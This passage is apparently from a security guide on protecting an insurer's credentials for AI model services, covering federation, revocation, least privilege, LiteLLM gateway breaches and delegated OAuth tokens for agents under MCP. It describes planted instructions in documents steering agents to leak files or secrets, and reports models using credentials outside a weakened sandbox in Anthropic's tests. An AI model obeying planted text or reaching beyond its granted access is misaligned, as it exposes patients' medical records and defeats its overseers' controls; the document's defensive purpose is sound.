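A stolen copy of the key keeps working until the last step, so a company that stops after the third step has changed its software but is still exposed to misuse of the old key. The insurer could disable the key for a few weeks before deleting it, so that an administrator can re-enable the key if a forgotten monthly report turns out to depend on it.

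The third step is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's library looks for credentials in a fixed order, and it checks for an API key in the application's environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) before it checks the federation settings. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warns that a leftover key "silently shadows federation". The application works and the insurer believes it has stopped using keys, but every call still uses the old one. Leftover keys can remain in container settings, in the secrets of build systems and in developers' shell profiles. Replacing the key with an empty value doesn't help, because the library then tries to sign in with an empty key, as the June edition of Anthropic's *WIF reference* explains.

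Codex uses the opposite order. If either of its two federation variables is present, it chooses federation over API keys and stored logins. A half-finished migration is therefore more likely to produce an error, which is inconvenient but much easier to notice.

### Rules that match too much

A rule that is too broad can let other programs in. The danger is greatest with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for code repositories, because GitHub uses the same issuer for all its customers. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a token signed by GitHub, so only the conditions in the rule distinguish the insurer's jobs from a stranger's.

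Both companies let a rule match the beginning of the subject claim, using an asterisk for the rest. A rule for `repo:insurer/*` accepts jobs from every repository the insurer owns, so an employee who can run a job in a neglected test repository could obtain the underwriting application's access. A rule for `repo:insurer*`, without the slash, is far worse, because it also accepts jobs from any GitHub organisation whose name starts with "insurer", and an attacker could register one.

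OpenAI's reference for Codex advises customers to match a specific repository, workflow file, branch or protected environment rather than everything an organisation owns. An example in Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* names one repository and its main branch, and the token expires after 600 seconds. The insurer is still exposed to anyone who can change the code on that branch, so it should also require a second person to approve changes there.

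The issuer for an AWS account or an AWS-run Kubernetes cluster belongs to one customer or cluster, so a loose rule is less dangerous. Such a rule could still let the insurer's test systems act as the underwriting application. Anthropic suggests registering separate issuers for production and test clusters.

### When the identity provider fails

Federation moves trust from a stored key to the identity provider. An attacker who steals the provider's signing key can validly sign whatever claims a rule requires, so even the most exact rule offers no protection. Anthropic acknowledges this in its guide and tells customers to combine federation with the identity provider's own controls, such as audit logs and restrictions on which workloads may obtain a token.

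Configuration mistakes at the identity provider are probably a more common problem than stolen signing keys. Davé gives the example of a Kubernetes service account that more programs can use than should. Every check would then pass, and Anthropic would issue a valid token to the wrong program.

An intruder who controls the underwriting application can request new identity tokens for as long as the break-in lasts, without attacking the identity provider. Federation still helps, because any tokens the intruder copied will soon expire once the insurer has removed the intruder from the server. A copied permanent key would keep working until somebody revoked it.

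### Cancelling a credential early

Whether the insurer can cut off a thief before a credential expires depends on the service. Long-term Bedrock keys are the easiest to cut off because their owner can deactivate, reset or delete them, as AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains. Doing so requires ordinary AWS credentials, so someone who has stolen only the Bedrock key can't reactivate it. Deleting the key leaves its dedicated user in the account, and the insurer should remove that user separately.

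Short-term Bedrock keys have no such switch. The insurer has to restrict the identity that created the key, either by denying it permission to use keys or by cancelling all its sessions from before a certain time. Cancelling the sessions also interrupts any legitimate work under them. To block the use of keys, the insurer must deny two permissions, because Bedrock accepts keys at two endpoints. If it denies only the older permission, the thief can keep using the key through the newer endpoint, Mantle.

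For Codex, disabling an OpenAI rule or identity provider blocks new exchanges and revokes the access tokens already issued through it. Editing a rule's conditions doesn't revoke any tokens, so an administrator who finds that a rule is too broad should disable it before correcting it. OpenAI's API tokens remain subject to the usual checks on the service account and project, so removing the account's access should stop them early. Otherwise, they expire within an hour.

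Certificates are harder to cancel because OpenAI doesn't check whether the issuing authority has revoked a certificate when a workload exchanges it for a token. The insurer would have to change its settings at OpenAI to exclude the stolen certificate, or use certificates that expire quickly.

At Anthropic, an administrator can archive a federation rule, which stops new exchanges immediately. But according to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, access tokens already issued through the rule remain valid until they expire. If a thief copied the 1,200-second token from the earlier example just after it was issued, the thief could still use it for up to 20 minutes after an administrator archived the rule. At the rate the thief in the Mexican developers' case was spending, 20 minutes of use would cost the insurer about $570.

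## Limiting what each identity can reach

A thief who copies an access token can use it until it expires. If the token allows only model calls, the insurer loses some money. If it also opens the files stored in the insurer's workspace, the thief could also take medical records. The usual safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. The principle is widely accepted but hard to apply, because someone has to work out what each job requires and do it again when the job changes.

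### A permission table for the insurer

Five identities do most of the work involving the insurer's models: the underwriting application, a developer, an administrator, a log reader and a training job. The log reader is a security or audit employee who examines the records of calls. The training job is a program that adjusts the insurer's open-weight model using the insurer's own documents. The search index in the table is a copy of the medical files, cut into passages that the application can search quickly. The three endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts calls, are Bedrock, the developer's API and the insurer's own vLLM server.

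| | Medical files | Search index | Model weights | Three model endpoints | Key management | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Read files the signed-in underwriter may open | Search, with the same limit | None | Call approved models on all three | None | Add entries |
| Developer | None | Search a test index of invented files | None | Call models in test projects | None | Read test logs |
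| Administrator | None | None | None | None | Create, disable and delete keys | Read the administrative log |
| Log reader | None | None | None | None | None | Read the administrative and access logs; the content log only with approval |
| Training job | Read an approved copy without names | None | Read the original, write a new version | None | None | Add entries |

Seventeen of the thirty cells say "None", and each of the other thirteen needs a reason.

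The application reads the files and searches the index to build the prompt. It calls all three endpoints because the insurer splits its traffic among them. It adds log entries because no other system can identify which underwriter asked the question. It can't change existing entries, so an intruder who takes over the application can't remove the traces of the break-in.

A developer has to test prompts on real models and read the resulting test logs, but invented files are enough for most of this work. Invented files won't reproduce every fault, so when a summary goes wrong on a particular hospital letter, the insurer can give one developer access to that letter for a day, once a colleague approves the request.

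The log reader needs the administrative and access logs to find out who did what. The content log repeats the medical text, so opening it should require a specific investigation and a second person's approval.

The training job reads the medical files the insurer wants the model to learn from and the original weights it starts from. It saves the new weights in a separate place, so a failed or sabotaged run can't replace the model in use. Its log entries record which files and weights went into each version. A trained model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, and removing names doesn't always make a medical history anonymous. The new weights therefore need about the same protection as the medical files.

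An administrator creates and removes keys, and reads the administrative log to check earlier changes. The entry "None" is less reliable in this row than in the others, because someone who can grant permissions can usually grant them to themselves. The insurer can set some limits at a level above the administrator's account, require a second person for the most dangerous changes, and make sure the log reader is someone other than the administrator.

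Some machine identities don't appear in the table. The vLLM server must read the model weights, and an indexing program must read every medical file to build the search index. Each should have its own service account. If the application used the indexing program's account, it could read every medical file.

### Roles and storage policies

The insurer can assign most of these permissions in named sets called roles. When an underwriter moves to marketing, an administrator removes one role instead of looking for dozens of separate permissions.

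Roles alone don't protect the medical files from a later mistake. Within one AWS account, a policy attached to either an identity or a storage bucket (a container for files) is normally enough to grant access to the bucket. If an administrator gives the developers a policy that lets them read all storage because it is convenient, they can also read the medical files, although nobody decided that they should.

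The insurer can prevent this by adding a rule to the bucket's own policy that denies access to every principal except the application, the indexing program and the program that prepares the training copy. An explicit denial overrides any permission, so the developers' new policy would have no effect on that bucket.

### Searching only what the underwriter may open

Each underwriter may open only the files of their own applicants. The application serves twelve hundred underwriters, so it needs access to the files of all their applicants. If it searches with its own permissions, any underwriter can ask which applicants in Lyon take epilepsy drugs, and the model will summarise the passages the application finds. Every permission check passes, because the document store checks only the application's identity. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide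 permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has few.

Instructing the model to keep other applicants' records to itself doesn't solve the problem. By then the records are already in the prompt, and a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake can bring them into the answer. The search has to leave them out:

1. The indexing program stores, with each passage, the number of the file it came from and a list of who may open that file.
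2. The application sends the underwriter's identity along with the search. It takes the identity from the login session, never from the text that the underwriter typed.
3. The index sets aside every passage that the underwriter may not open, then ranks the rest by relevance.
4. The application checks the document store's current permissions for the few files it found, and only then builds the prompt.

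The third step works better if the index checks permissions before it picks passages. Suppose an underwriter may open 1% of the files, and the index picks the ten most relevant passages before checking permissions. For a general question, the underwriter will be allowed to see an average of only 0.1 of those ten passages. The search will usually return nothing even when the right letter exists, and a developer under pressure may remove the check to get results.

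The fourth step is necessary because the index's copy of the permissions may be out of date. Without this step, an underwriter who left a case at nine in the morning could search its files until the next indexing run.

If the application saves summaries to avoid paying for them twice, it also has to check the requester's permissions before showing one again. A nightly report that isn't run for a particular underwriter has no user permissions to apply, so it should run under its own narrow service account. If another system has to know which underwriter the application is acting for, the application needs delegated permissions.

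### One rule for every AWS account

A large company may have hundreds of AWS accounts, and it can't count on every administrator to write careful policies. A service control policy sets limits for all of them at once. It can take away an identity's permissions but can't grant them, so each identity still needs its own. These policies don't restrict the organisation's management account, so the insurer shouldn't run models there.

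AWS provides three condition keys for Bedrock's API keys. A condition key is a fact about a request that a policy can test, not a credential like an API key. One identifies the service that a new API key is for, another gives the new API key's lifetime in days, and the third shows whether an API key being used is short-term or long-term.

AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* recommends long-term keys only for software that can't use anything else, such as a packaged product that expects a fixed key. Suppose the insurer has one such product, called claims-scanner. It could apply this policy to the whole organisation:

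```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "LimitKeyAge",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:CreateServiceSpecificCredential",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "iam:ServiceSpecificCredentialServiceName": "bedrock.amazonaws.com"
        },
        "NumericGreaterThanIfExists": {
          "iam:ServiceSpecificCredentialAgeDays": "30"
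        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "LimitKeyType",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "bedrock:CallWithBearerToken",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "bedrock:BearerTokenType": "LONG_TERM"
        },
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:user/claims-scanner"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement stops anyone from creating a Bedrock key that lasts more than 30 days. The "IfExists" suffix makes the denial apply even when a request specifies no lifetime, which might otherwise produce a key that never expires. The service name condition limits the rule to Bedrock, so it doesn't affect credentials for other AWS services, such as the code store CodeCommit.

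The second statement blocks everyone except claims-scanner from using long-term keys. The block covers old keys, which the first statement doesn't affect because AWS checks a key's lifetime only at creation. Claims-scanner's own old key is the only one that neither statement blocks, so the insurer has to replace it by hand.

The policy doesn't apply to short-term keys or to Bedrock's Mantle endpoint. The insurer should add a denial for Mantle if nothing there needs a key.

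Claims-scanner also needs its own narrow policy. The default policy covers not only Bedrock but also encryption keys, virtual servers and AWS's software marketplace, and AWS suggests replacing it if it allows too much. An administrator can instead attach the key to an existing user, but the key then has all of that user's Bedrock permissions. Testing the policy on one test account first is sensible, because a mistake in an organisation-wide rule can stop every application that calls Bedrock.

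### Private network routes

Bedrock normally accepts calls from anywhere on the internet if the credentials are valid. AWS sells a private connection between a customer's network and Bedrock, but the public address stays open after the connection is set up. The insurer therefore also needs a policy that denies the application's Bedrock calls unless they arrive through the private connection. With that policy in place, someone who steals the application's AWS credentials can't use them to call Bedrock from a machine outside the insurer's network.

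The rule doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, and it doesn't cover the developer's own API. The insurer can limit access to that API with a list of permitted IP addresses, if the provider offers one. Such a list works well for servers with fixed addresses but badly for employees who travel.

### Projects, workspaces and lists of allowed models

Model developers let a customer divide its organisation into projects or workspaces, each with its own keys and limits. The insurer should have at least one for production and another for tests, so that a programmer's key can't reach anything the underwriting application has stored. This separation works only if administrators restrict each key to one workspace.

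Limiting a project to a list of allowed models keeps costs down and, more importantly for the insurer, stops developers from switching the application to a model it hasn't tested. The insurer tested a particular model on medical summaries before letting the results affect prices, and a newer model may change those summaries in ways nobody has checked. The list should name exact versions where possible, since a provider may point a general name such as "latest" at a different model.

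On Bedrock, the application's permission policy can set the same limit by naming the models the application may call. The insurer's own vLLM server offers only the models loaded on it, as long as the reverse proxy blocks requests to change which ones are loaded.

### How administrators sign in

Single sign-on lets employees reach a provider's console through their company's login system. When an administrator leaves the insurer, disabling their company account locks them out of every provider's console. They could still get in if a provider also accepts a separate password they know, so the insurer should turn off other ways of signing in. It will probably want to keep one emergency account for days when the login system is down, with the password in a safe and an alert whenever the account is used.

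Multi-factor login requires a second proof besides the password. A code from a phone is much better than a password alone, but a fake login page can pass a typed code to the real one within seconds. A hardware security key or a passkey resists this attack because its response is tied to the genuine site's address. Administrators should use one of these, since their accounts can create keys and turn off logs.

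Single sign-on and a second factor don't cover what happens after login. API keys don't use single sign-on, and the user that AWS creates for a long-term Bedrock key has no second factor.

A breach at LiteLLM, an open-source gateway project, involved this weakness. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the breach to a file that reached a public code repository in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental tool that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The team removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

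The tool needed a token only so that agents could propose code changes. This token gave access to every repository the project had. GitHub can ask for the second factor again before a sensitive action, but not for tokens of this kind, which it issues after a completed login. A service account limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would have given the attacker far less access.

The attacker then stole similar tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so the two engineers' tokens were enough. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. The insurer should therefore keep administrators' tokens out of its tools and put its approval rules where no single administrator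 can change them.

### Model servers without a lock

Many programs for running AI ship without authentication. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists Ollama, which runs open-weight models, the application builders Flowise and Langflow, and several databases for AI search. Wiz also found self-hosted models in 63% of cloud environments. A program without a login is reasonably safe while it accepts connections only from the laptop it runs on. It becomes risky when someone opens it to a colleague and, in doing so, to everyone else.

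*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a Wiz scan of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Of these, 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. If no authentication had been set up, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator, a default that the project has since changed.

The figure covers only gateways exposed to the internet, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of all companies with a gateway leave it open. Some of the 295 may be abandoned tests, or decoys run by other researchers. Even so, an open gateway can be worse than an open model server, because outsiders may be able to use every paid model behind it rather than just the computing time of one machine.

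For its own model, the insurer should configure the vLLM server to accept connections only from the reverse proxy, and the proxy to accept them only from the insurer's network. It should also scan its own addresses from outside that network, because a machine that someone temporarily exposed to the internet won't be on any official list.

### The case for an AI gateway

If the insurer has twenty applications that each use all three model services, it has to manage sixty credentials without a gateway. A gateway reduces that to twenty-three, one for each application and three for the gateway to use with the services. LiteLLM calls the credentials it issues to applications virtual keys. A virtual key works only at the gateway, so a developer who publishes one by accident exposes very little if the gateway is closed to the internet.

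The gateway can also apply one list of allowed models and one set of spending limits to all three routes. Most usefully for the insurer, it can record which application and underwriter made each call, in the same format for every service. These advantages probably explain much of the popularity of LiteLLM, which, according to Shriki, is present in about a third of cloud environments.

### The case against it

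All the credentials are then in one place, and in 2026 attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM itself.

The first time, on 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. These versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and anything stored in environment variables, where many companies keep their model keys. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM suspected that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, wrote in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the project owner's GitHub account closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. It concluded that the attackers very likely controlled that account too.

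LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, though it told anyone who had installed the software during a window of more than five hours to check. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that credentials from more than 2,500 organisations may have leaked. This figure counts possible exposures, not known thefts.

Companies that ran the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were unaffected in March because the image used fixed versions of its components. LiteLLM then began signing its images so customers could verify their origin. Neither precaution helped on 21 October, when the attacker with the stolen GitHub tokens released version 1.107.0. LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*), and the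 Docker images also contained it. The malware copied provider keys from the gateway's database and requested the credentials of the server's own role from the cloud platform.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) gives Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is surely lower, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, but within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which models they could be used to run. A rule that accepted Bedrock calls only through the insurer's private connection would have made those tests fail.

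Attackers also break into individual gateways. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reprints a July 2026 investigation by the security company Darktrace. On 12 June, a server named LiteLLM-Proxy, which had permission to use Bedrock, began mining cryptocurrency. Its remote login port was open to the internet. Darktrace saw many short connection attempts there but couldn't confirm that any had succeeded, and it found no evidence that the attacker had used a known flaw in LiteLLM.

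Wiz's decoys still point to that second possibility. Attackers used a flaw in LiteLLM to install a miner on them, downloaded from the same server that appears in Darktrace's investigation. In Darktrace's case, someone using a different identity tried and failed to run Bedrock models the day after the mining began, but Darktrace couldn't connect the two events.

In SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), the security executive Sean Malone said that such intrusions had been common since at least 2018, and that this one mattered only because a gateway holds so much. The miner's owner seems to have had no interest in what else the gateway held, but attackers did take credentials in a LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft (2026) investigated. They took the provider keys and the database password from the gateway's environment variables,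 then used the password to copy the virtual keys.

The gateway's internal roles can fail too. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that let a user with the lowest default permissions become an administrator and run code on the server. If developers and the underwriting application share a gateway, flaws like these remove the separation between them.

### A gateway the insurer could live with

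With twenty applications and three services, the insurer would probably still be better off with a gateway than with sixty scattered credentials, though it might not be if it had only two applications. If it uses a gateway, it should design it assuming that someone will eventually break in.

- **Few permissions.** The gateway's service account should be able to call approved models and do nothing else. Microsoft advises customers to give gateways the protection they give their most sensitive stores of secrets, and to keep the gateway's database on a private address.
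- **No permanent keys.** Where a provider supports workload identity federation, the gateway can hold access tokens that soon expire.
- **A short list of destinations.** The March and October malware sent stolen credentials to domains that looked like LiteLLM's own. An employee reading the traffic records might have missed them. A firewall that let the gateway contact only the model services and a few other approved addresses would have blocked both.
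- **Separate gateways.** If developers have their own, they can try new versions and settings without putting the underwriting traffic at risk.

Updates are harder to get right. PyPI or LiteLLM withdrew the malicious versions within hours, so a company that waits two or three days before installing a new release would have avoided both. But Wiz found that attackers often exploit flaws in this kind of software as soon as a fix appears in the public code, which is a reason to install fixes immediately. The insurer could delay routine releases by a few days but install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has read the changes. Waiting is less risky if the gateway can't be reached from the internet.

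After a break-in, the insurer should rebuild the server before entering new keys. Microsoft found that intruders had altered an installation of RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with AI, to copy each provider key as an administrator typed it in. Any replacement keys entered on that server would have been stolen too.

Short-lived credentials do not protect the text of prompts and answers, because the gateway handles all of it. At twelve calls a second, an intruder in the gateway could read about 7,000 prompts in ten minutes, many containing parts of someone's medical file.

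## Giving AI agents access on a user's behalf

The insurer's underwriting application follows steps a developer wrote in advance, but in an AI agent, the model chooses the next action. An agent asked about an applicant's heart problems might open the medical file, find a reference to a missing kidney test, search for the result and then look up an unfamiliar drug in an outside database. No developer decided on that sequence, so nobody can work out the agent's permissions just by reading its code.

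The agent needs credentials for every system it uses, and the text it reads can affect what it does with them. An instruction hidden in a doctor's letter could make an agent search other applicants' files, whereas in the old application it could spoil one summary.

A log entry for an agent's action has to record the agent, the person it was acting for and the permission that person gave. If the entry names only the person, an insurer, for example, can't tell whether an underwriter or a program opened a file. If it leaves out the permission, nobody can check later whether the agent went beyond its task.

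### Borrowed logins, service accounts and delegated tokens

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the underwriter's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, calls this common and warns that the practice makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, particularly when organisations share health information. The agent can also do everything the underwriter can. If the underwriter has two hundred open applications, a planted instruction could expose two hundred medical files.

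If the agent has its own service account, the log records the agent's name but not the underwriter's. The account also needs access to the data on all twelve hundred underwriters' applicants, which brings back the confused deputy problem.

A delegated token is an access token that names both the underwriter and the agent and limits the agent to what the underwriter has approved.

| Design | What the agent can reach | Whom the log names | Where it fits |
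|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the underwriter can | The underwriter | Nowhere near medical files |
| Own service account | Everything the account can | The agent | Jobs without a user, such as a nightly report |
| Delegated token | What the underwriter approved, if both may have it | Both | Work for a particular person |

Most organisations haven't reached the second row. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest use credentials meant for people. Delegated tokens take more work than any of these, because the insurer needs a server to issue them and every system the agent uses must support them.

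### Exchanging a login for a ten-minute token

OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, lets a person give a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. An authorization server checks who is asking and issues access tokens. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program present tokens it already has and get a different one back. Workload identity federation uses a similar exchange, but the program acts only for itself.

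Suppose an underwriter asks an agent to summarise one customer's file, number A-20417. The exchange could work like this:

1. The underwriter, already signed in, approves a request for the agent to read this file for ten minutes. The insurer stores the approval under the number grant-7719.
2. The agent's software sends two tokens to the authorization server. The subject token identifies the underwriter, and the actor token identifies the agent. The request also names the document store and the file.
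3. The authorization server checks both tokens. It then confirms that the underwriter may open the file, that this agent may do this kind of work, and that the approval covers the request.
4. The authorization server issues a new token, and the agent's software presents it to the document store.

The third step needs the most care, because the OAuth standard leaves its rules to whoever runs the authorization server. A poorly configured server could issue a token with all of the underwriter's permissions. The actor token also matters. OAuth allows an exchange without one, but the new token may then name only the underwriter, so the log wouldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the underwriter's, just as with a borrowed login.

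The new token would contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.insurer.example",
  "sub": "underwriter-0412",
  "act": { "sub": "file-summary-agent" },
  "aud": "https://files.insurer.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634600,
  "jti": "token-58c1",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "medical_file",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "A-20417"
    }
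  ],
  "grant_id": "grant-7719"
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the underwriter, the actor (`act`) is the agent, and the audience (`aud`) is the document store. The issue and expiry times are given in seconds and are 600 seconds apart. OAuth permissions are usually scopes, which are short names such as `files:read`. That scope would cover every file the underwriter is allowed to open. The `authorization_details` claim comes from a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, and can name a single file. The grant number is the insurer's own addition.

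When the agent reads the file, the document store adds an entry to its log:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T09:03:12Z",
  "agent": "file-summary-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "underwriter-0412",
  "permission": "grant-7719",
  "action": "read",
  "resource": "medical_file/A-20417",
  "token_id": "token-58c1",
  "decision": "allow"
}
```

The document store writes the log entry because the agent's record of what it read could be wrong. The log includes the token's ID but not the token, so someone who can read the log can't reuse the token.

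If the agent requests another customer's file at 09:05, the document store rejects the request because the token covers only one customer's file. A request at 09:11 fails because the token expired at 09:10. The log should include both rejected requests, since an agent that requests a file outside its task may be following a planted instruction.

Medical text the agent has already read stays in the model's context (the text it is currently working with) after the ten-minute limit. An agent that can also send email could send that text anywhere, so the insurer has to restrict the agent's other tools as well.

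It also has to decide how often to ask for approval. An underwriter who must approve every search and lookup will soon stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief keeps sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop. Here, one approval that covers a single file for a set period is probably about right.

### Why a token should work at only one service

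If the agent used a single token for both the document store and the outside drug database, someone at the database could copy the token and use it to read the medical file. Separate tokens with different audience claims prevent this.

A service that calls another service should get its own token for that service instead of passing on the agent's. Suppose the document store needs a scanned letter from an archive. If the archive accepted the agent's token, the agent, or anyone who copied the token, could go straight to the archive and avoid the document store's checks.

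The audience claim doesn't stop a thief from copying a token and using it at the service it was issued for. For that case, NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which, like a client certificate, requires the program to prove that it holds a private key.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, and the agent's software contains an MCP client that calls it. The current version is dated 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a first connection to a protected server in roughly these steps:

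1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server answers with a 401 error that tells the client where to find a description of the server. The error can also list the scopes the call needs.
2. The client finds the authorization server's address in the description and records that server's exact name.
3. The client opens a browser, where the user signs in and approves the access. The client's request must state which MCP server the token is for.
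4. The authorization server returns a one-time code. If the reply includes the name of the authorization server, the client must check it against the one it recorded. This prevents a malicious authorization server from tricking the client into sending it a code from an honest one.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret that it created before the login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
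6. The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server must reject a token meant for any other service.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to check that a token was issued for it, and forbids the server to pass the client's token on to another service. These are good rules, but the check depends on an authorization server that can issue tokens for a particular service, and some can't. The client must name the MCP server when it requests a token, even if the authorization server ignores the name. In that case, the operator may be tempted to turn off the check to get the connection working.

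Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in the July version of MCP and notes that all of them apply familiar OAuth ideas. Some are meant for agents that work for hours and find partway through that they need more access. An MCP server can respond with a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before.

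This saves the user from repeated logins, but it also means an agent's token tends to gain permissions during a task and never lose any. The insurer would do better to issue a separate token for each medical file. It should also avoid giving this agent a refresh token, which a client can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Under MCP, the authorization server decides whether to issue one.

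Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules for it cover only HTTP connections. A server that runs as a local program instead takes its credentials from the environment, often from environment variables, which the LiteLLM malware searched in March.

The rules also don't describe token exchange or require a token to name the agent separately from the user, so the insurer would have to add both to its own authorization server. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) describes an extension released in June that lets a company's identity provider grant access to every approved MCP server when an employee logs in. That would spare twelve hundred underwriters a series of browser approvals. However, approving the document store as a server grants much broader access than approving one customer's file.

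### Keeping secrets out of the model's text

The agent's software needs the token, but the model doesn't. A secret in the model's context can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's saved memory and code the model writes. An attacker can also plant an instruction telling the model to reveal it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps API keys out of the model's context. The model picks a connector, a named link to an outside service, such as "GitHub". A separate component, the vault, holds the key and adds it to the outgoing request only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector. An AI gateway does much the same for the keys used to call AI models.

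The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs an agent's code. Each experiment had one connector and a fixed set of probes, and they wrote down the result they expected from each probe beforehand.

With the GitHub connector, a call to GitHub succeeded although the code that made it contained no key. The researchers then searched for the key in 20 environment variables and 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials. They also called OpenAI's API and echo services, which send back whatever they receive. None of these checks revealed the key, and OpenAI rejected the calls because they carried no credential. The code also couldn't reach the addresses where cloud platforms give credentials to their machines.

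All 16 probes gave the expected result. The other connector, to an economic data service called FRED, was secure but didn't work. The vault was set up to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the call. The researchers counted this separately from the security probes. The failed call makes the FRED experiment less convincing, because no successful call confirmed that the vault was sending a working key.

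Sixteen probes of one product by its maker are a small test. The researchers didn't test redirects, in which an approved address forwards a request elsewhere, or approved services that had been taken over. They also say that hiding a key doesn't limit what it can do. For example, an agent that has never seen the key can still ask the vault to delete a repository. On the researchers' own rough scale, the vault lowered the risk from a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

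The insurer should therefore combine the two methods. The vault would hold the ten-minute token for file A-20417, and the model would request the file by number.

Agents may also find credentials that nobody gave them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may use forgotten credentials to get more. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The vault does not protect an old key that a developer left on the same machine, so the insurer has to find and remove those keys before running an agent there.

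### Chains of agents

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 standards, laws, papers and industry reports and found five gaps that none of them closes. Three of these gaps apply directly to the insurer's agent.

- **Intent.** A valid token shows what the agent may do, but not whether a particular action is what the underwriter wanted. Reading the file to look for an excuse to raise the price would pass every check.
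- **Chains of delegation.** An agent may give part of its work to a second agent, which may use a third. No widely used standard lets a service verify the whole chain.
- **The agent's own identity.** Someone can change an agent's instructions or tools, or run many copies of it, while its name and credentials stay the same.

The other two are governance that is hard to inspect or enforce, and the work of keeping such systems running. That work could be considerable, since one cited analysis found 144 non-human identities for every human one in large organisations.

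They conclude that more engineering alone won't close the gaps and that agents need identity systems designed from first principles. But NIST and Tabata expect solutions to build on established standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet's main standards body, takes the same view. Employees of AWS and OpenAI helped write the draft, but it has no official standing, and the March version expired on 1 October.

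For one agent working for one underwriter inside one company, the existing standards seem good enough. The ten-minute token needed only OAuth, two extensions and one extra claim. Chains of agents are harder to handle. If the summary agent passes the test results to a second agent, token exchange can record both by placing one `act` claim inside another. But under the standard, services base their decision on the user and the current agent, and earlier agents are recorded for information only. The standard also doesn't require each new token to allow less than the one before. NIST mentions a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to help with this.

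### NIST's project and delegation between companies

NIST has not yet published a practical guide to agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to build and demonstrate working examples. Most of the paper's questions are still difficult, including how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The project would cover agents but not systems that only retrieve and summarise documents, so it would not cover the insurer's present underwriting application.

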